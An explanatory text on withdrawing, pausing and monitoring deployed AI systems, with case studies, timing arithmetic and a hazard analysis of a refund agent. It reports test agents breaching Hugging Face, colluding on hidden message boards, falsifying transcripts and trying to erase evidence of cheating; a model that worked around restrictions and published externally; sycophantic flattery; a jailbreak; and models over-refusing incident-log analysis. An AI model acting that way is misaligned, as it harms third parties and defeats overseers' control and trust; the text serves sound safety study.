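Most of the five kinds have recent examples. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The release combined a limit on users with a limit on uses, but Anthropic imposed both from the first day and was not correcting a fault.

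OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Dual-use requests are those whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This approach seems sensible when a flag may be wrong, because a chemist flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps their account.

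Among restrictions on released models, limits on how often a model can be used have the weakest recent example. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. The company gave no safety reason, so the cap was probably commercial.

The suspension is the clearest case of a shutdown, although the government had ordered only a limit on who could use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after release. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide. Its other models kept running. *The US government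 just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) pointed out that even US citizens lost access. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that a developer can block only groups it can identify, and that people who reach a model through another company's application are especially hard to identify.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check the claim about the other models. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who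 could have used another model.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Requests that Fable 5 blocks now go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

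### Releasing to a few people first

Developers can release a model in stages to find faults while few people have it. The old version keeps running while a small share of traffic goes to the new one. If no problem appears, the developer widens the share, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone. A developer can also start with chosen users. On September 30, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

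How much a trial can reveal depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a trial of 100,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about ten times, and the chance of missing it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A one-in-a-million fault should appear 0.1 times on average, and the chance of missing it is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

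Suppose the service handles 10 million conversations a day, so this trial covers 1% of its traffic for one day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would reach about ten people in the trial, compared with about a thousand on the first day of an immediate full release. That reduction is well worth a day's delay. But a one-in-a-million fault will probably go unseen in the trial, and after full release it will occur about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need about three million conversations, which would take a month at 1% of traffic. A wait that long may be justified if the fault is recommending a lethal dose, but not if it is a clumsy phrase.

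The calculation also assumes that the people in the trial resemble everyone else, but volunteers who enjoy new software may never ask the questions that trigger the fault. It further assumes that somebody recognises the fault when it happens. If people notice only one occurrence in ten, the chance of missing the once-in-10,000 fault rises from almost nothing to about 37%.

### Going back automatically

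An automatic rollback sends all traffic back to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit. It is quick because the old version is still running, but the limit is hard to choose. Suppose the old version normally draws 20 complaints per 100,000 conversations, and a fault in the new one adds ten more. Because complaints vary by chance, a limit of 30 per 100,000 conversations would reject a sound version about 2% of the time and catch the faulty one only about half the time, even though the fault would almost certainly have occurred in some of those conversations. Over a million conversations, a sound version would draw about 200 complaints and the faulty one about 300, a difference that chance would rarely hide.

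In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staging and rollback on simulated robots whose handling skills received six rounds of upgrades. In the simple arrangement, each new version replaced the old one immediately. In the staged arrangement, a new version first had to pass compatibility checks and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. It then ran as a shadow, beside the old version but without control of the robot, before taking over under monitoring.

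By the last round, 60% of activations in the simple arrangement were unsafe. The staged arrangement had none in any round, and its robots completed 67.4% of their tasks, compared with 72.9% for the others. Running new versions as shadows caught 40% of the faults that the sandbox had missed. When a version began to go wrong after activation, rollback succeeded 79.8% of the time. These percentages come from simulated robot skills, which are too different from a chatbot with millions of users for the figures to carry over. The rollback failures still matter, because people tend to talk about rollback as if it were an undo button. Even when it works, it only restores a version of the software and can't retract an email that an agent has already sent.

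In practice, people still make most of these decisions. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that much of the detection of problems is automated, while people still do most of the investigation and response. There is little evidence that the methods work. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in a live system, and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

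### Five days with a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it because it made the model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

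The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward during training. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression as evidence, and OpenAI relied on the test results and released the model.

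The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and read feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly fixed much of the problem. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

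A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the problem was common enough for a few testers to sense it in ordinary conversation. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had helped train the model to please people, so a flattering model was likely to pass. An automatic rollback tied to user ratings would have had the same weakness. The testers' vague unease was better evidence, and it came early enough that acting on it would only have delayed the release.

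OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback. The company hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Pausing a model inside the company

A year later OpenAI caught a different problem before public release, after giving some staff access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that the model sometimes worked around restrictions to continue a task when earlier models would have given up. OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing tests had missed this behavior, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks.

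OpenAI's engineers then turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they trained it to retain them. They added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it, and they made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. Before restoring access, they replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

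This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI ran the replay and graded the misses itself, and didn't publish the number of replays or misses. The model's behavior varies between runs, so it may not have attempted the same thing in the replay. The cases also came from the failures that had prompted the new safeguards, which may not handle new failures as well. OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring. By the time it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

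Limited internal use kept the number of people exposed small, but in one case the model published a result outside the company against its instructions. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, other people had already read it and used the method in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement in training small models, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

### Why companies hesitate

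Withdrawing a model harms customers who have built it into their work, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could lead to deaths. They say developers and customers should agree on fallbacks beforehand and write into their contracts that the developer may restrict the model in an emergency. Contracts that guarantee minimum uptime also need an exception for emergencies, or the company will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model too early. Fallbacks have limits, though, and it may be wiser to keep AI out of some decisions altogether, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

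There is little evidence so far of how well this would work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Fable 5 had been out for three days and the GPT-4o update for four when they were withdrawn. Few customers can have come to depend on any of them, and users of the last two could switch to other models from the same company. Withdrawing a model that hospitals have used for two years would be much harder.

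Lost revenue is also an obstacle to withdrawing a model. A company that withdraws one out of caution has to issue refunds, damages its reputation and loses customers to less careful competitors. Service credits may limit the damage to its reputation, but they add to the expense. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a mutual fund, like those shipowners use, that companies would pay into and could draw on to recover part of their losses when they have to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules against free riders, since a company that expects compensation might take less care before release.

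Common rules would help more, because they would also bind competitors. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low. A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute, though it would not have settled the disagreement about how much risk to accept.

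Fixes can also cause new faults. Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, and OpenAI deliberately set the monitor for its long-running model to interrupt readily at first. O'Brien and colleagues say developers should test a repair for new problems before restoring service. Testing takes time, which is a good reason to restrict the model first and repair it afterwards. Going back to a familiar version is usually safer than rushing out a new one, but it also restores the faults of that version.

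### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these responses helps much once people hold their own copies of a model's weights. The developer of a hosted model can accept a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million fault because it can still act when the fault appears. An open-weight developer loses that ability once it publishes the weights, so it has a stronger reason to run a long hosted trial first and to decide in advance which findings would stop publication.

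Open copies can also make hosted models harder to protect. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use it to devise attacks that get past a second company's filters. The second company shuts off access to its own model for everyone rather than limiting it to approved customers, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

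Companies that rent out computing may retain some control over a released model. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most large-scale use of AI runs in data centres belonging to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, whoever made the model. A provider could find out which customer is running a harmful copy and switch it off. Providers already bill customers by the hour for chips, so they could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number. These measures might stop a large commercial service built on a dangerous model, but they wouldn't stop a copy running on somebody's own machines. A provider that can't see what its customers compute also may not know which model to look for.

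## How quickly must a problem be noticed and acted on?

A developer that can still withdraw a model has to do so before the harm becomes serious. How long that leaves depends on how fast the harm grows. The developer's response takes up four delays, one after another:

- Noticing lasts from the first harmful event until a person or a program raises an alarm.
- Understanding lasts until staff know enough about the problem to choose what to do.
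- Deciding lasts until somebody with the authority to act has made the choice.
- Acting lasts until the measure has taken effect everywhere it needs to.

In the clinic, it took from Monday evening until Tuesday morning to notice the problem and about an hour to understand it. Deciding what to do and doing it took almost no time, because the pharmacist already had a rule to follow and didn't need to know what had caused the errors. Staff usually need to know much less to stop a system than to repair it, so a company wastes time if it waits for a full explanation before stopping one.

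### Steady harm and doubling harm

Suppose a faulty assistant gives 10 wrong answers an hour, and an alarm goes off after 200 of them, which takes 20 hours. Staff then need three hours to understand the problem, two to decide what to do and one to switch the assistant off. In a second case, a harmful program starts on one computer, and the number infected doubles every two hours. The alarm goes off at 1,024 computers, which also takes 20 hours, and staff again need six hours to respond. After T hours, there are 10T wrong answers in the first case and 2^(T/2) infected computers in the second.

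| Delay | Length | Wrong answers by the end of it | Infected computers by the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 hours | 200 | 1,024 |
| Understanding | 3 hours | 230 | 2,896 |
| Deciding | 2 hours | 250 | 5,793 |
| Acting | 1 hour | 260 | 8,192 |

When harm accumulates at a steady rate, noticing it quickly matters most. An alarm twice as sensitive would go off after 100 wrong answers, ten hours sooner, and cut the final total from 260 to 160. Deciding instantly, with the original alarm, would only cut the total to 240.

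If the number of affected computers doubles every two hours, and the alarm goes off at 1,024 computers but the response takes another six hours, the total reaches 8,192. Seven eighths of the harm then comes after the alarm. An alarm twice as sensitive would go off at 512 computers, only two hours sooner, and reduce the total to 4,096. Deciding instantly would also save two hours and give the same total. Removing all six hours after the alarm would keep the total at 1,024. To achieve that with a better alarm alone, the developer would need one eight times as sensitive, which would go off at 128 computers.

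An hour saved in noticing a problem reduces the total harm as much as an hour saved in acting on it. A better alarm saves many hours when harm is steady, but when harm keeps doubling, each further improvement in the alarm saves only one more doubling time. The obvious place to save more time is then in the meetings and phone calls that follow the alarm.

### A test that spread to another company

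In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI's own technical report. In the test, ExploitGym, agents receive a software flaw and must write a working attack on it. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to contain them. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

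Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from this unsolved group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

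| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an internal software service, and reached the internet | One OpenAI team saw signs of both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to that service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service, causing an outage on July 4 | OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
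| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response |
| July 10–13 | Found Hugging Face passwords and keys that were exposed online, then broke into its production systems | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, not knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
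| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly the next day |

The agents did less damage than their access might suggest. Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

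### Where the time went

Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI noticed nothing for more than eight days, then took another five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. The July 19 alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face only when it found the company's credentials in the agents' files. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

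If we count from late May, detection no longer looks like the main failure. One team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access nearly eight weeks before anyone stopped the runs in July, and the on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or what the communication between agents meant, so they didn't have the whole picture when the evaluations resumed.

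OpenAI's repair closed the route agents had used to gain administrator access. It also erased the message board, but only because the rebuilt service started empty. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the first runs that METR examined had started.

The long delay may also have made the agents harder to contain. The main model was trained partly while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more frequent over one of its training runs, and it thinks training reinforced the habit. Stopping in May might have prevented some of this, but even a very fast response in July would have come after the model had learned the habit.

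Hugging Face had its own delay. The break-in happened on a Saturday, and the company cut the agents off on Monday, about 58 hours after the first data leaked. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but its systems didn't raise their severity or connect them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious signal now pages a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

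Hugging Face's staff then lost time trying to understand the attack. They tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models refused much of the work because attack logs resemble an actual attack. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. Developers accept that their models will refuse some legitimate requests in order to block attackers, and these refusals can slow down people responding to an attack.

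### Harm that comes in jumps

The incident's growth slowed and then jumped, unlike either pattern in the example. Three hours after the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted there, and three hours later the number was 76. It jumped on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI started further batches of agents, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Just launching no new batches would have kept many of them out.

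The attack itself also came in bursts. Hugging Face counted 1,135 actions on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11, after agents had found a way in. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Responding a day late would have done Hugging Face little harm before July 11, but a delay of the same length starting that morning would have spanned most of the break-in. Staff who see only the quiet period can't easily tell how much time they have left, and this is a reason to treat a broken boundary as urgent even when it has caused no harm.

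Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat and partly, it seems, because so many agents had stopped. The remaining agents still copied private source code the next day.

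### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. The system reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

The timing is plausible. The agents had broken the rules on internet access more than three days before the first data leaked, and the main message board had dozens of users by early July 9. Many wrote openly in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task or unethical. A monitor that flagged only one in twenty of these agents would have had a good chance of catching at least one of the first 53:

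1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%

This calculation probably overstates the chance of detection because it treats the agents as independent. Most were copies of one model, so a monitor that missed one might miss the others for the same reason. Still, the number of agents gave a monitor many chances to catch one.

It is less clear how much the result owes to hindsight. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it flags) for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. It describes this improvement when discussing its reviews of past training and test runs, and doesn't say whether the monitor behind the paging claim was tuned the same way. If it was, the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch problems it hadn't been tuned for. A fairer test would run the June version of the monitor on the July records, or the present version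 on a different incident. OpenAI hasn't published results from either test.

However, the claim doesn't depend entirely on tuning. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but it didn't run those monitors on these evaluations. The June version might have been good enough if OpenAI had used it. OpenAI's monitors might also have caught the first message board, which appeared during training in May, but the company doesn't say whether they covered those runs.

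A test on known misconduct also does not measure false alarms. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so much of the agents' legitimate work looks suspicious, and tens of thousands of agents were running. If the same monitor had paged staff fifty other times that week, they might well have started to ignore the alerts. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

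The records a monitor would have read may also not have been accurate. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, and agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor would probably have had enough evidence to notice the problem in July. A monitor might have less evidence with newer models that write down less of their reasoning.

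Outsiders haven't checked the paging claim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned fixes were outside its agreed scope, and that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence for the claim is OpenAI's own statement and a test the company designed after it knew the answer.

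### Would staff have acted on a page?

Paging staff ends only the first delay, the time before someone notices the alert. On July 19, staff began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert, and at that pace a day's warning would have been ample. On June 27, they investigated an alert, correctly traced it to ExploitGym, and advised letting the run continue. If staff had been paged on July 9, they might have responded in either way.

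The June response is not very surprising, because the agents were taking a hacking test and signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet reported any harm, either. By July 19 the evidence was much more alarming, since agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, although staff didn't yet suspect a link with Hugging Face.

On the other hand, a page that quoted an agent's reasoning would have been better evidence than the network alert of June 27. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised, which would be hard to mistake for a normal test. Better evidence would probably have helped, but the June decision suggests OpenAI also needed a different rule about what to do when in doubt.

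### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Its monitoring system is designed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

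Under the rule, a run should stop unless someone can show that the alarm is false. Previously, a run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. Staff can no longer keep a run going just because they are still investigating, which shortens the time spent understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

If everything goes to plan, the order to pause comes within an hour of the flag. On July 19, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's systems at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Some of these belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. If the rule had covered that kind of alert, a pause by 13:03 would have come before the agents read them. In the doubling example, cutting the time after the alarm from six hours to one would reduce the total from 8,192 computers to 1,448.

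The rule still has gaps. The first 30 minutes are only a goal, and they start when a monitor flags something, so the rule doesn't cover activity that no monitor flags. The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. The staff on call on June 27 knew that the activity was real, but they might have called the alarm false because they thought a hacking test explained it. To fix this, OpenAI would have to define a false alarm as one where the agent stayed within its limits, whatever the purpose of the test.

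Acting on a problem also takes time. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and fully blocked new ones on July 20. On July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across all its systems by model, task or type of work.

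### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

A rule to pause when in doubt is of little use if the person on call has to find an executive first. OpenAI's new process lets paged staff end the experiment themselves. The company also plans to decide in advance who may isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. Its published plan lists these decisions but not which roles will make them, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who approves a restart is also responsible for the research schedule.

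If someone wrongly stops an internal test, some hours of computing are wasted, but colleagues can resume it later. Wrongly restarting a test can be more serious because it may let a known problem continue. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a test on weak evidence, but to let only a few restart it, once they have strong evidence.

The restart on July 7 shows what the second group needs to know. OpenAI had found and repaired a serious fault, so resuming was reasonable if that fault was the whole problem. But a reviewer with the reports from May and June would have seen that agents had been looking for ways around their limits for weeks and might find another. Before approving a restart, the people responsible should collect earlier alerts about the same model or test, including those that staff dismissed. OpenAI now decides restarts separately for each kind of work, with conditions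 on network access and monitoring.

### Automatic shutdown or human decision

OpenAI aims eventually to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. In the meantime, it is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't answer within a short time.

Speed is the obvious argument for automation. At the average rate on July 11, the agents took about 160 actions in half an hour, more than a person could read carefully in that time. Programs also work at weekends, when many of this incident's important events happened. A program applies the same threshold each time, whereas people get used to alarms and start approving things without looking, as the testers of Claude Code did.

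People are better than automatic systems at working out what an alarm means. They can ask a colleague whether an odd action was authorised, and see when stopping a system halfway through a task might do more damage than letting it finish. An automatic shutdown also lets anyone who can trigger a false alarm interrupt the service.

Which is better in a given case depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that would occur while a person reviewed it, and C the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing first and asking afterwards is cheaper on average when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

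p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that half an hour of unchecked activity would do $50,000 of harm, and that pausing an internal test needlessly costs $2,000. An automatic pause is worthwhile if at least 3.8% of alarms are real, or about one in 26. If the same alarm would shut down a live service at a cost of $200,000, at least 80% of alarms must be real. Even the internal test would need a more precise monitor than the classifier in the earlier example, for which about one alarm in 54 was real. Faster-growing harm raises H and strengthens the case for pausing first.

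ExploitGym was close to an ideal case for automatic pausing because no customer depended on it and its agents had the skills to do a lot of damage quickly. A hospital's prescription system is a much worse case, unless staff have a fallback ready. For most systems, it seems best to have a program pause the system in a way that staff can easily reverse, and then have a person decide what happens next. False alarms would waste some computing time, but the slow human steps would not add to the harm.

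An automatic pause should freeze the agents and keep their records. In July, some of the agents tried to force their working environment to reset because they thought this would erase evidence that they had cheated. A shutdown that wiped the environment would have erased that evidence too. The pause should also run on separate machines with separate passwords, because on July 19 the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm.

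## How are hazards found and safeguards planned before a system is released?

An automatic pause that runs on separate machines, with its own passwords, has to be built before the emergency in which it is needed. To know that they need one, planners have to work out what could go wrong with a system that may exist only as a design. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have methods for this. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits software well because it also covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken.

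Older methods mostly look for parts that can fail. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw at Google Maps that such a search could easily miss. An outside partner sends Google successive lists of closed roads. In the first design, a program compared each list with the previous one and sent only the changes to the map. If the message that 25th Street had closed got lost, the next list would still include 25th Street, so the program would find no change. The map would keep showing the street as open, even though each part had worked as designed. Engineers found the flaw while the system was still a design document. In the revised design, the program also receives the closures that the map shows.

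The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to read customers' complaints and issue refunds. The shop refunds about 80 orders a day, averaging $40 each, and wants to know what safeguards it needs before it lets the agent handle money.

### Step one: losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. The shop could lose money, and customers could lose money that the shop owes them. (A full analysis would also cover customers' private details.) The team then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, which is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition of a potential source of harm. The shop has two:

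- A refund that the shop does not owe is on its way to somebody.
- A customer who is owed a refund is still waiting for it after ten days.

A dishonest customer is not a hazard in this sense, because the shop can't control who writes to it. A misread photo of a damaged shoe is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, because a team that starts with the causes it already knows may overlook others.

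Staff may still have time to act after a hazard occurs and before it causes a loss. If a refund takes a day to reach the customer's bank, the shop can cancel it during that day. The team therefore turns the first hazard into two rules. The shop must not send refunds it doesn't owe, and if it does send one, staff must find out in time to cancel it.

### Step two: who controls what

Next the team draws a diagram or table showing who can give commands to whom and what information comes back.

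| Who gives commands | Who or what receives them | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Agent | Install a model version and a system prompt | Test results before release |
| Customer-service manager | Agent | Set the refund policy, pause and restart the agent | A monthly total of refunds |
| Agent | Payment system | Pay a given amount for a given order | Confirmation of each payment |

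The table shows that the manager has the authority to pause the agent but would learn of a fault only from the monthly total, so the agent could overpay for weeks.

Gaps of this kind are common. According to Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, software developers at Google usually design the commands carefully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback. In one analysis there, a diagram with only four boxes showed the team that one program lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

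### Step three: unsafe commands

The team then checks every command for situations in which it would create a hazard. STPA calls these unsafe control actions and sorts them into four types, which apply to commands from people as well as from software.

| Type | The agent's command to pay a refund | The manager's command to pause the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command that is needed | The agent does not refund a customer whose return has reached the warehouse. | The manager does not pause the agent while it is overpaying. |
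| Giving a command that creates a hazard | The agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded. | The manager pauses the agent when no staff are available to issue refunds. |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse has confirmed the return. | The manager pauses the agent a day after the overpayments begin. |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act | The manager ends the pause before engineers have fixed the fault, or leaves it on for weeks afterwards. |

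Every entry has to name a situation, because paying a refund is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. A refund of the wrong amount belongs to the second type.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete, which is useful, but a team may still miss some situations. The clinic's planners could have written "the assistant drafts a dose from a wrong body weight" in the right row without thinking that the weight might be in pounds.

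### Step four: causes, and what to build

In the last step, the team works out how each unsafe command could come about, and why a correct command might have no effect. The results are called loss scenarios. Three of the shop's would be:

- The payment system pays a $60 refund, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent concludes that the payment failed and tries three more times. The shop owes $60 and pays $240.
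- A customer writes that the manager has already approved a refund. The agent takes this as an instruction and pays.
- The manager pauses the agent. It stops reading complaints, but 150 refunds are already waiting in the payment system and go out anyway.

In the first scenario, the agent acted reasonably on a false belief about what had happened. Better feedback would help, though better reasoning might not. In the third, the manager did the right thing, but the command didn't reach far enough.

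From scenarios like these the team writes its design requirements:

- Refund numbers: every refund carries a number, and the payment system ignores a number that it has already paid.
- Spending cap: the payment system rejects any refund above the price of the order. Once the day's refunds reach $5,000, it blocks the rest until a person lifts the block.
- Delay with notice: refunds above $200 wait for 24 hours, and the manager immediately receives a message listing them.
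- Log: for each refund, the system records the order, what the amount covers, the customer's messages, the records the agent consulted, and the versions of the model and system prompt.
- Stop button: anyone on the customer-service staff can press it. It freezes payments already waiting as well as new ones, and staff get confirmation that payments have stopped.
- Kept versions: engineers keep earlier versions of the agent and regularly test that they can go back to them.

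The cap is set in the payment system so that a customer who persuades the agent to ignore its instructions still can't change it. If the block on further spending lifted automatically at midnight, a fault that began on Friday evening could cost $20,000 by Monday morning, because the agent could spend up to the cap on each of four calendar days. Requiring a person to lift the block limits the cost to $5,000.

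However, the cap can cause the second hazard. If the shop recalls a faulty product and owes $30,000 in refunds on one day, most of those customers will have to wait. The team must therefore also require that staff can raise the cap or pay refunds by hand. Leveson and Thomas expect this sort of backtracking and tell analysts to revise earlier steps as they learn more.

### What the plan leaves possible later

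Six weeks after launch, the shop's engineers rewrite the system prompt to make the agent friendlier. The agent begins to refund a $6 delivery charge with every order, which the shop's policy doesn't allow. This adds $480 a day, raising total daily refunds from about $3,200 to $3,680, still well below the cap. An accountant notices only after ten days, when the shop has lost $4,800.

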